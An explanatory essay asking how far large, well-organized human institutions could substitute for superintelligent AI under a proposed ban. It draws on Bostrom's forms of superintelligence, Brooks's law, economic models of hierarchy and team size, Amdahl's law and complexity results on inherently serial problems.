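# Can large human organizations substitute for superintelligence? Coordination costs and the limits of dividing intellectual work

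## What an organization would have to do to match a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that would far outperform the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Most writing on the subject is about computers, but people have long exceeded the limits of a single mind by working together. Organizations run hospitals and design every part of a smartphone, which no one person could do. If humanity permanently gave up advanced AI and put the effort into larger and better organized human institutions instead, how much would it lose?

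Some legislators now want to forgo superintelligence. In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and direct the government to seek agreements against it in the rest of the world (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim. The American bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

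The philosopher Nick Bostrom told IBTimes UK, a year after his 2014 book *Superintelligence* came out, that it would be a "great tragedy" if nobody ever developed human-level AI. Yet he has also made a good case that people can increase their collective brain power without thinking machines. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), which shares its title with the later book, suggested that human brain power is the main thing that sets the pace of civilization. People can get more of it by adopting better norms of argument, improving institutions such as peer review and the patent system, building better tools for collaboration, or bringing more people into the work.

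### Three forms of superintelligence

How well such measures could substitute for a superintelligence depends on what it would have been good at. Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

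Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that does what a human mind does, but faster by several powers of ten. At ten thousand times human speed, it could do 40,000 hours of thinking in a four-hour afternoon. That is about four and a half years without sleep, enough for a doctoral thesis. Such a system suits serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Bostrom defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system across many general domains. It suits problems that people can split into parts, solve separately and recombine, and problems that need many kinds of knowledge at once. Because the improvement must be so large, Bostrom would not count a world with 50% more people or a better format for conferences. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology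 and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion people would include 700,000 of them.

MegaEarth only gets the benefit if those 700,000 people find something to discover and somebody notices that they have done so. One commenter under *Superintelligence 5* doubted that this would happen. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, and by the commenter's own unpublished tally, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organization, because scientists cannot absorb, or even hear about, most of what other scientists find. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said that within a few years the simplest publishable experiment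 there went from wiring up a single sheet to stacking several pristine layers in exact positions and then destroying the base beneath them. The tally can't settle the argument, but the answer matters because better organization could help scientists absorb discoveries but could not make the remaining ones easier.

A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Nobody can point to an example, so Bostrom argues by analogy with animals. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and some whales have much bigger brains than people do, but neither has anything like human language or science. These abilities evidently depend on something in the design of the human brain, and not just on numbers, organization or brain size. Another change of that sort might make it possible to solve problems that no number of present-day humans could. Bostrom guesses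 that the parts of these problems depend on one another so heavily that nobody can solve or check them piece by piece, and that they may include some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategy.

Collective intelligence fits somewhat awkwardly in this scheme. *Superintelligence 5* treats it as a means of getting faster or better results, and tentatively concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could do, at least as well, because it would not have to split up the task or communicate between the parts. An obvious objection is that a group brings together people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

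### Throughput and latency

The bakery also illustrates two meanings of "fast". *Throughput* is how much work a system completes in a given time. *Latency* is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. Ten bakers with ten ovens make ten times as many cakes a day as one baker. But a customer who orders a single cake still has to wait for it to bake, and the other nine bakers can do very little to shorten that wait.

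Adding people to an organization mostly adds throughput. Suppose the job is to find one fact on the internet. *Superintelligence 5* estimates that a person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one, depending on how much their individual times vary. If everyone needs between nine and eleven minutes, the quickest of the ten still needs about nine. But if each minute of searching has the same chance of success however long one has been looking, the first of ten independent searchers will find the fact in a tenth of the time on average. Research involves both kinds of search, so the time saved by adding people varies with the problem.

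An organization can also be slower than the people in it. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react immediately, as any individual could, but the company's collective intelligence plays no part in that moment. Its managers thought about theft months or years earlier, when they worked out the procedures and arranged for an employee to be there.

### How high the bar is

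*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a concrete standard for superintelligence. It describes a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. They spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology, textbooks and education of 2010. On this account, a superintelligence is an AI system that reliably beats such groups on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

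The standard specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep moving. A team that could use anything it invented might even build a superintelligence first and then give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough to do this with 2010 technology.

No human organization meets this bar. A present-day laboratory would beat the 2010 team on some problems because it has newer instruments and software, but Genewein and colleagues require a win on virtually all of them. They also set a very high human standard, the best that a large group drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or a team of ideal size. People who already call corporations superintelligent must be using a much lower bar. It is therefore more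 useful to ask how large the gap is, and on which tasks, than to ask whether an organization can be a superintelligence.

A superintelligence that does in one year what 20,000 experts do in ten completes 200,000 expert-years of work in that year. A human organization could match it by hiring 200,000 experts for a year if the problem divided perfectly and sharing it out took no time or effort. In real projects, some steps have to wait for others, and people spend time on meetings, reports, and redoing what a colleague has already done. *Coordination cost* is the time, information and effort that people lose because they share work instead of doing it in one mind. The thought experiment assumes that its experts are "well-coordinated", so a real organization starts out behind them.

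The American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a far lower threshold. It defines superintelligence to include any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. That covers much of what Genewein and colleagues call human-level AI. The lower threshold matters because software is easy to copy, and they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence. Under such a ban, organizations would have to rely on people and on software less capable than people.

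### Too slow, or out of reach

The claim that organizations can't match a superintelligence may mean that they would take longer to reach the same results (a limit on *rate*) or that they could never reach some results, however long they worked (a *ceiling*). These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for a limit on rate is not evidence for a ceiling.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives two examples of the limits of adding people. No number of people could program an operating system in one minute. The only obstacle there is speed, since companies do write operating systems over several years. The article also says that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity before anyone else had would probably fail, although Einstein succeeded.

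The example of ten thousand average physicists who can't match one Einstein is meant to illustrate a ceiling on what organizations can do. It's plausible enough to bet on, but nobody has run the experiment. Even if it's right, Einstein was human, and an institution that recruits widely enough can employ someone like him along with the ten thousand. The example would show that average physicists don't add up to an exceptional one, which is a good reason to care about whom an organization hires. It wouldn't show that some theories are beyond every human organization. History can't easily support that stronger claim, because discoveries that humans are unable to make don't appear in the record.

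In one sense, every ceiling on what people can work out is a limit on speed. Bostrom points out that an average person with unlimited paper and time could work through by hand any computation that a computer can perform, so there is no absolute barrier, at least for tasks that come down to computation. In practice, though, a billion steps at one per second would take a person about 32 years, while a modern processor finishes them in roughly a second. The person would also need a program to follow, so somebody would have to design a superintelligence before anyone could imitate it this way.

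Whenever there is a deadline, slowness limits what an organization can accomplish. AISafety.info mentions chess at one second per move, where a committee that takes an hour to find the best move has already lost. Strategy against an opponent often involves such deadlines, but basic science mostly doesn't, because the laws of physics don't change while researchers work.

People who would benefit from a discovery may not live long enough for human organizations to make it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that, for the interests of people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A cure that human institutions take eighty years to find would come too late for someone who is seventy today. Someone who gives future generations equal weight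 would consider the same delay a much smaller loss. So two people could agree on how much slower human organizations are and still disagree about how much humanity would lose by relying on them.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom also distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, the problems it can solve as it is, from its *indirect reach*, which adds the problems it could solve by first building something more capable. This distinction bears on what a ban would change. Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, since each has its own strengths, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the others. Present-day humanity has this indirect reach too, assuming people will eventually build some form of superintelligence.

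Under a permanent and effective ban, that supposition no longer holds, at least for machines. People would be limited to what they can achieve with the institutions, training and tools they may still build, which might be quite a lot. A ban on AI does not forbid biological enhancement of human brains, and Bostrom allows that a collective could become so tightly integrated that it turned into a quality superintelligence. But he expects better organizations to yield at most a weak form of superintelligence in the long run, and thinks they would more likely play an enabling role by helping people solve problems faster. One of those problems is how to build superintelligent machines, so a ban would remove part of the value he sees in better organizations.

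### Where a group's advantage comes from

A group can outperform its individual members in four main ways. The simplest is to add people. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. Members can also specialize, which is why a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. They can choose among ideas, as a trivia team does when it picks the answer it finds most credible. Finally, they can catch one another's errors.

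Extra people, specialization, choosing among ideas and catching errors help a group in different ways. Adding people increases how much a group gets done but may not shorten the time each task takes. Specialization can let a group do a task that no single member would have had time to learn, and Genewein and colleagues name it and parallel work as the two main sources of human collective intelligence. Choosing among ideas only helps if someone has had a good one. Catching errors seems to have a similar limit. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. Groups did substantially better on the problems that anyone solved, but nobody solved the last two. Most of the suggestions that groups rejected on those two were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer spotted the mistake, but the groups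 still found no answer.

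## Theory: the cost of communication as organizations grow

A person can use anything they know, but a group can use what one member knows only if that member tells the others. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with homing pigeons. A flock has more senses and memories than a single bird, but no bird can think directly about something that only another bird remembers. Passing information on takes time and energy, and the more a signal contains, the more likely it is to go wrong. Communication therefore gets harder as organizations grow, and economists and engineers have tried to work out how quickly the difficulty increases.

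### Pairs of people and late projects

If everyone in a group of n people may need to talk to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Making the group a hundred times larger, from 10 people to 1,000, multiplies the number of pairs by more than ten thousand, from 45 to 499,500.

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) uses the number of pairs of workers to explain why software projects run late. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, noticed that managers planned in "man-months", as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. That's true of reaping wheat, where the workers don't need to talk. In software, every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and this training grows in proportion to the number of people. If each part of the work also needs separate coordination with every other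 part, that effort grows with the number of pairs. Past some point, adding people makes the project take longer.

In Brooks's example, three people expect to finish a job of twelve person-months in four months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. That leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it in, which calls for four and a half people, so the manager hires two more. One of the original three then spends a month training them, so the team gets only two person-months of work done. Five people now have one month to do the remaining seven person-months of work. They also have to split the work five ways instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks estimates that the product arrives as late as if nobody had joined.

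This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks introduced the law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", and it applies more narrowly than people often assume. Much of the loss in the example comes from people joining halfway through, and a team that started with five people would have avoided it.

Brooks also thought that small teams would be too slow for some large projects. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, with over 1,000 people at the peak. He imagined giving the job to ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed that their lighter communication made them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed ten years, and by then the product might have been obsolete. The real organization delivered in a few years, but it used far more labor to do the same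 work.

It is hard to tell how much of the lost productivity was due to communication. Brooks reports figures from Joel Aron of IBM, who sorted nine large systems by how much their programmers and parts interacted. Programmers wrote 10,000 instructions per person-year on systems with very few interactions and 1,500 on systems with many. But a program whose parts interact heavily is probably harder for anyone to write. Figures from John Harr of Bell Telephone Laboratories have the same problem. Teams of 60 and 83 programmers produced roughly 500 to 600 words of code per person-year, while teams of 9 and 13 produced over 2,200. But the large teams were writing control programs, and the small ones were writing language translators.

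Programmers who work alone also slow down as the job grows. In one set of measurements that Brooks cites, a program half as long took less than a quarter of the time. Some of the difficulty of large projects therefore comes from the size of the problem and isn't a coordination cost, because a single mind would face it too.

### Why the number of pairs does not cap size

Few organizations require everyone to talk to everyone else. Brooks wrote that the purpose of organization is to reduce the amount of communication people need, and a simple model shows how large the reduction can be. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026), a paper on training teams of AI agents to work together, assumes that each channel between two members takes up a share c of each member's time. If all n members talk to each other, each has n − 1 channels and spends c(n − 1) of their time coordinating. In a reporting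 tree, where everyone but the person at the top has one boss, there are only n − 1 channels in total. Each channel takes time from two people, so the average share is 2c(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2c however large the organization becomes.

Suppose each communication channel takes 1% of a person's time and there are 50 people. If everyone talks to everyone, each person spends 49% of their time coordinating, compared with an average of about 2% if they are organized as a tree.

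The gap widens quickly as the group grows further. If everyone talks to everyone else, a group of 50 has 25.5 people's worth of working time left, and no larger group has more. At 100 people, each person spends 99% of the day talking, and the group does the work of one person. If those 100 people are organized in a tree, they still have 98 people's worth of working time.

An organization can get most of this benefit without a strict tree. Suppose 1,000 people form 100 groups of ten, and each group sends one representative to deal with all the other groups. There are 4,500 pairs inside the groups and 4,950 pairs of representatives, for a total of 9,450, less than 2% of the original 499,500. Lera and Sornette (2019), in *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations*, give the general rule. When everyone talks to everyone, the total communication cost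 grows as the square of the number of people, N². One layer of well-chosen groups reduces it to N^(4/3), and with enough layers it grows only slightly faster than N.

Lera and Sornette also consider what would happen if people couldn't form subgroups. Past a certain size, adding people would reduce a group's total output, and large societies would break up into independent bands. They suggest that this limit might explain why one person can maintain only about 150 stable relationships. But they call the model plainly contrary to fact as an account of production, because the output of large firms and countries tends to grow roughly in proportion to the number of people in them.

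The 2% is still too optimistic for people. Brooks called the tree a "barely passable approximation" to how people in a project really communicate. Authority can run down a tree, but a programmer often needs to know what someone in a distant branch is doing, and organizations set up committees and task forces to fill the gaps. (The AI teams that Zarov and colleagues measured spent much more than 2% of their time coordinating, although the share grew with team size roughly as it would in a tree.)

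Another way to avoid those conversations is to publish everything to everyone. The OS/360 project gave each programmer a copy of the full project documentation. Within six months it was five feet thick, and programmers had to file about 150 changed pages a day. Each person's reading grows with the number of people writing. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed instead that programmers should not see the inner workings of anyone else's part. Brooks replied that this is sound only if somebody has specified perfectly how the parts connect, and that relying on such perfection was "a recipe for disaster".

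### What a hierarchy costs

An average of 2% can also hide a much heavier load on one person. If one manager supervises the other 49 people directly, and each of them spends 1% of their time communicating with the manager, the manager spends 49% of the day communicating with them. A hundred direct reports would take up the whole day. Large organizations therefore need layers of management. With ten reports per manager, 1,000 workers need 111 managers in three layers, and information from the workers passes through two of those layers before it reaches the top. Each step takes time and loses some detail as managers summarize what they were told.

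The economist Roy Radner modeled that delay in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). He treats managers as information processors with limited capacity, and judges a firm by how many managers it employs and how long they take to turn incoming information into a decision. He then works out which networks of managers are efficient, meaning that no other network would be faster without needing more people.

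Adding up a long column of numbers shows the tradeoff. One clerk needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 figures. If handing over a subtotal takes no time, 32 clerks can finish in 36 steps by each adding 32 figures and then combining their subtotals in pairs, and 512 clerks can finish in ten. Going from one clerk to 32 makes the work about 28 times faster, but going from 32 to 512 makes it less than four times faster. No number of clerks can finish in fewer than ten steps, because each addition combines only two numbers. Doubling both the length of the column and the number of clerks adds just one step, so delay in a well-designed hierarchy grows with size, but slowly.

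Zarov and colleagues derive a stricter limit for short jobs. If coordination stops all work for as long as one worker would need to do the part of the job that a team can share, no team of any size will finish the job sooner than that worker would alone.

Whether delay makes large organizations worse depends on how quickly their information becomes outdated. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) consider a firm that must keep estimating the total demand at many sales offices. A large firm could copy the factories of ten small firms and produce at least as much as they do. But if it copied their forecasting departments, it would have to combine ten forecasts, and by the time it did, the data would be older than what the small firms use. This delay can limit how large a firm should be when demand varies independently in each market.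 But if demand in every market follows the same trend, with some noise, a large firm has an advantage because it can make one forecast from a modest sample and spread the cost over all its offices.

In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt found that the best hierarchy is larger if lower offices can make some decisions themselves. Accumulated delay and the cost of administrators still limit its size, and the best size is smaller when the environment changes faster.

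Stale information, like deadlines, is a bigger problem for strategy than for basic science. When researchers' knowledge of what their colleagues have tried goes out of date, the likely loss is some duplicated work. A research field also makes few decisions that have to combine the latest information from every laboratory.

The attention of the people at the top is another limit. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that coordination must pass through a "single brain" because it means comparing every decision with all the others. A model Luis Garicano published in 2000 shows how an organization can reduce the number of problems that reach the top. Production workers learn to solve the most common problems and send the rest to specialists, who pass on what they can't solve, so the ablest people see only the unusual cases. Garicano derives this as the natural arrangement when it is hard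 to find the person who knows the answer.

*The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* applies a related model to lawyers in the United States and estimates that hierarchy raises their productivity by at least 30%. The figure depends on the model being right, because nobody tested it by removing hierarchies from law offices.

### How large a team should be

People in a large team may want different things, which Becker and Murphy (1994; first published 1992) count among the costs of coordination in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. Members have more reason to slack off when each gets a smaller share of the proceeds. Anyone whose task is essential can hold out for more money. Adding separate specialists also makes it more likely that one of them will mislead or misunderstand another.

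Becker and Murphy weigh these costs against the benefits of specialization. Making a product takes many tasks. A person working alone must learn them all, while each member of a team of n people learns only one nth of them and gets better at those. The net output of each member is B(H, n) − C(n), where B is the benefit of specialization, H is how much general knowledge people have, and C is the cost of coordinating the team. Without coordination costs, the best team would include everyone in the market. With them, the team should grow only until the extra benefit of another member equals the extra cost.

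As a made-up example, suppose each member of a team of n people produces 10√n units of output and loses n units to coordination. Net output per member is then highest in a team of 25, where each person produces 50 and loses 25. In a team of 100, each person would produce 100 and lose all of it. If better management halves the coordination loss, the best size rises to 100 and each member nets 50, twice as much as before.

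These 100 people still lose half of what they produce to coordination, as the 25 did, because the team grew when coordination became easier. So large coordination losses in a big organization don't prove that it is badly run. It may have grown until adding more people was no longer worthwhile.

Becker and Murphy assume that general knowledge makes specialized training more productive, so in their model the best team size also grows, and workers specialize more narrowly, as a society learns more. Probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, against over 75% of American physicians when they wrote. Adam Smith had attributed specialization mainly to the size of the market. Becker and Murphy reply that if this were the main limit, the several pin factories of Smith's England should have merged and divided the work more finely, though they concede that both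 sides can reinterpret such examples. Still, there is some hope in this model for anyone who wants to rely on human institutions, because the best team size can change. Enforceable contracts, trust and good laws all lower the cost of coordination and so make larger teams worthwhile.

### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two abilities that are easy to lump together. *Competence* is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. *Coordination* is whatever lets people work well with others, including shared norms, cheap communication and compatible goals. In the example that opens their paper, the output per worker of a firm with m workers is

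L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m)

Here L is the firm's competence and y is the average coordination ability of its members. The factor with φ is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The next factor is workers' gain from building on their colleagues' work, and the last is the loss from splitting their attention among those colleagues. Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75.

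When y is below 1, the attention lost eventually outweighs what colleagues contribute, and output per worker peaks at a firm size of φ/(1 − y) − 1. Competence doesn't appear in that expression. Better coders and writers raise the output of a firm of any size, so training or enhancing the members would leave the best size alone unless it also helped them work together. Coordination ability changes the best size a great deal:

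| Coordination ability (y) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × L |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 × L |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × L |

Going from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times larger, from 6 people to 174, but only about doubles what each worker produces. That is a large gain by the standards of management reform, but very small compared with the speed advantages that people discuss for a superintelligence.

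Firms can also exceed the best size. With y at 0.75, twelve coders produce 59.5 units as two firms of six and 57.2 as one firm of twelve, only 4% less. The formula has no equivalent of Brooks's law, because each added worker raises a firm's total output, even far beyond the best size. Making an already large firm a thousand times larger multiplies its output by about 178 when y is 0.75 and by about 500 when y is 0.9. A government that badly wanted a result might accept these diminishing returns to scale.

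At y = 1 the peak disappears. Above that threshold, which Imas and colleagues call *supercooperative*, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a big enough market a single giant firm takes over. They argue that people stay below it because human attention and memory are limited, summaries written for others leave out much of what the writer knows, and people have their own careers to look after. Copies of an AI system might avoid these problems, since they can hand over their complete working state and pursue the same goal. Imas and colleagues consider whether they will an empirical question, and cite evidence that current AI teams coordinate badly.

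An organization just above the threshold would look much like one just below it at any size that could exist on Earth. In an organization with a y of 1.01 and a million workers, the benefit of members' contributions to one another outweighs the loss from divided attention by about 15%. For this advantage to double output per worker, the organization would need around 10^30 workers.

The same example shows how a team can beat an AI that is more capable than any of its members. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Imas and colleagues measure competence by the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either score is low, so each person alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scored 4 on both skills would be more than twice as competent as either person,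 but the team would still outperform it, provided the AI coordinated no better. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*.

People whose only strength is working with others can also be worth hiring. A coordinator who scores 1 on both skills but has a coordination ability of 0.97 would produce little more than two units alone, yet raises the output of a firm of six specialists from about 83 units to 91.

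Mosaic intelligence can make up for members' weak skills, but it can't make a team better at any skill than its best member, because the team's score on each skill is an average of its members' scores. An AI that scored 6 on both skills would code worse than every coder and write worse than every writer, but its competence of 6 would still beat the team's 5. Diversity helps an organization outperform a moderately good generalist, but not for long if the generalist keeps improving.

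### How far to trust the model

Imas and colleagues describe their formula as "a little 'ad hoc'" and say they chose it to make the numbers concrete. Nobody has measured y for a real organization. The sizes in the table also depend on φ, and doubling it would raise the best size at y = 0.75 from 6 to 13. The general model in the rest of the paper makes weaker assumptions. It still allows output per worker to peak at some size, and the largest firms still have either diminishing or increasing returns, but the model does not determine which of the two applies to people.

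For a firm of 100,000 people to be at its best size, the formula requires y to be about 0.99998. Employees of real firms probably don't coordinate that well through personal ability alone, so y probably also depends heavily on departments, procedures and layers of management. The model has no internal hierarchy, so it can't be used to estimate how much a better one would help.

A more serious limitation for the comparison with superintelligence is that the model measures the quantity of output. If two firms of six coders produce 59.5 units between them, a customer can buy all of it. Human institutions that want more of something could therefore get around diminishing returns by setting up more firms of the best size. This doesn't work for a single hard problem. If a hundred separate teams each complete the same third of a proof, the other two thirds are still missing.

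The other models don't fill this gap. Radner's managers process information in ways they already understand, and Becker and Murphy's workers know which tasks make up the product. Garicano's model does include problems of varying difficulty, and its hierarchy passes each one to somebody who can solve it, if the organization employs such a person. A problem too hard for the people at the top stays unsolved, however easily everyone below them communicates.

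## Theory: which problems can be divided among many people

Suppose one institute wants to work out what each of the roughly 20,000 genes in a genome does, and another wants a new theory of gravity. Both could hire thousands of people. The genome institute can assign each new hire a gene, but the gravity institute has no similar list of tasks, and its director may not know what work to give the thousandth physicist.

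Suppose, using made-up times, that each of the genome's roughly 20,000 genes takes one person a month, and that everybody also has to wait a year in total while a few people agree on standards and merge the results. One person working alone would need almost 1,700 years. A thousand people would need 32 months, and 20,000 people would need 13. Hiring more people would hardly help, because 12 of those 13 months are spent waiting.

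### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that processors run into the same limit. If n workers can share a fraction p of a job equally, and only one worker at a time can do the rest, they finish faster than a single worker by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a project would take one person 100 months, and 90 of those months of work can be shared. A thousand people would finish in just over ten months, 9.9 times as fast as one person. No number of people could finish ten times as fast, because the other ten months of work can't be shared. Most of the gain comes from the first people added. Nine people would finish five times as fast as one person, and 81 would finish nine times as fast.

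| Share of the work that people can divide | Speedup with 10 people | Speedup with 1,000 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A mind that runs ten times as fast as a person's speeds up every step, so it finishes the same project in exactly ten months, only slightly sooner than the thousand people. Greater speed would shorten the project further. At ten thousand times human speed, Bostrom's figure, it would take about seven hours, while everyone on Earth working together would still need ten months.

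This comparison holds only if the ten unshared months consist of thinking. If people spend five of them waiting for a telescope to collect data, the fast mind has to wait those five months as well, and it finishes only about twice as fast as the thousand people. Faster thinking should therefore matter most in fields like theoretical physics, and less in fields where researchers wait for cells to grow.

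John Gustafson, another computer scientist, replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. With another 20,000 people, the genome institute could catalogue a second genome in the same 13 months, which would double its throughput without changing its latency. The gravity institute wouldn't benefit from expanding its output this way, because it wants only one theory.

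Amdahl's law leaves out the time and effort of coordinating, so real teams do worse than the table shows. But p can change if somebody finds a way to share work that used to need one person at a time. Whether such a way always exists is a question in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

### Problems that may have no shortcut

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, people can fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the easy ones.

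Under the formal definition, a problem is *parallel*, roughly, if the time it takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size, while the number of processors grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Adding up a column of figures is parallel because doubling both the column and the number of clerks adds just one step. Liu and colleagues call any other problem *inherently serial*.

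One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell's state after a million updates that is much quicker than working out the rows in order. Liu and colleagues say the same of predicting the motion of many colliding particles, and they hypothesize that it also applies to answering mathematical questions and making sequences of decisions.

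Nobody has proved that inherently serial problems exist among those an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such problems exist, as most experts do. The best evidence comes from a large family of problems called *P-complete*. A fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), but people have looked for one for decades without success.

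Even a much weaker question, whether parallel work can always speed up a computation by a factor of at least some power of the problem's size, was still open in November 2026, according to *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (Blin, Couto and colleagues, 2026). The general speedups that researchers have proved either save only a logarithmic factor or need exponentially many processors.

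Enough workers could speed up even a calculation whose steps must be done in order. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, and the result after step 500 must be a digit from 0 to 9. One team can do the first half while ten other teams each start the second half from a different digit. When the first team finishes, the teams keep the second half that started from the correct digit and discard the other nine. Eleven teams have halved the time. But if the intermediate result has 30 digits, this method needs 10^30 teams. Similarly, a research institute can prepare for all the outcomes of an experiment if there are only three, but not if the next question might be almost anything.

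Recent results in complexity theory are a reason not to treat the experts' belief in inherently serial problems as a theorem, though they don't settle whether such problems exist. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem takes exponential time, and that both companies then proved another prominent conjecture. He had lowered his confidence that P differs from NP (that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution) from 97% to 95%, and the proof raised it to 96%.

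Researchers can also find a parallel method after a long time without one. In June 2026, five researchers gave a fast parallel method for pairing off two groups of people so that everyone gets a willing partner. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, says the problem had been open since the 1980s. This was less surprising than a fast parallel method for a P-complete problem would be, because researchers already had a parallel method for this problem that used random numbers.

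Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns only exact answers in the worst case. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may still handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or get close enough. Blin and colleagues study the example of finding the largest group in a social network in which everyone has at least three friends inside the group. You can start by removing everybody with fewer than three friends, but this may leave some of their friends with too few, who must then be removed too, and the removals can spread through the network. The exact problem is P-complete, but a fast parallel method can estimate the highest number of friends that such a group could require to within a factor of slightly more than two.

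Blin and colleagues also prove a limit that depends on no conjecture and applies to a setting closer to that of an organization. Each member of the network knows only their own friends, and in each round can send each friend one short message. For some networks of a million people, finding out whether any such group exists takes on the order of a thousand rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although a message could cross the network in a few dozen. The proof lets members think as much as they like between messages, so making them smarter wouldn't remove the limit, though letting them send longer messages could.

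It is harder to say what these results imply about finding a theory of gravity, because that is a single problem and complexity theory classifies infinite families of problems by how the work grows with their size. An institute could also leave long chains of mechanical steps to ordinary computers. The serial work that would still slow it down is the steps that need human judgment, which no known theorem covers.

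### Finding the right way to split a problem

In 1962 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained why so many complicated things can be divided into manageable parts. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between them are weak, though not negligible. His example was a building divided into rooms, and the rooms into cubicles. Heat evens out quickly within a cubicle, more slowly across a room, and most slowly across the building. To predict the temperature in one cubicle over the next few minutes, you can ignore the far end of the building. Over a longer period you need to know about the other rooms, but only their average temperatures.

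Simon also told a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever a customer calls, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those, and so on, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

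The genome is nearly decomposable. Genes affect one another, but a person studying one gene can ignore most of what people studying other genes are finding and correct the entry for that gene later. An organization can assign a team to each group of related genes and hold occasional meetings between teams. Teams whose genes interact weakly will then need little communication with each other.

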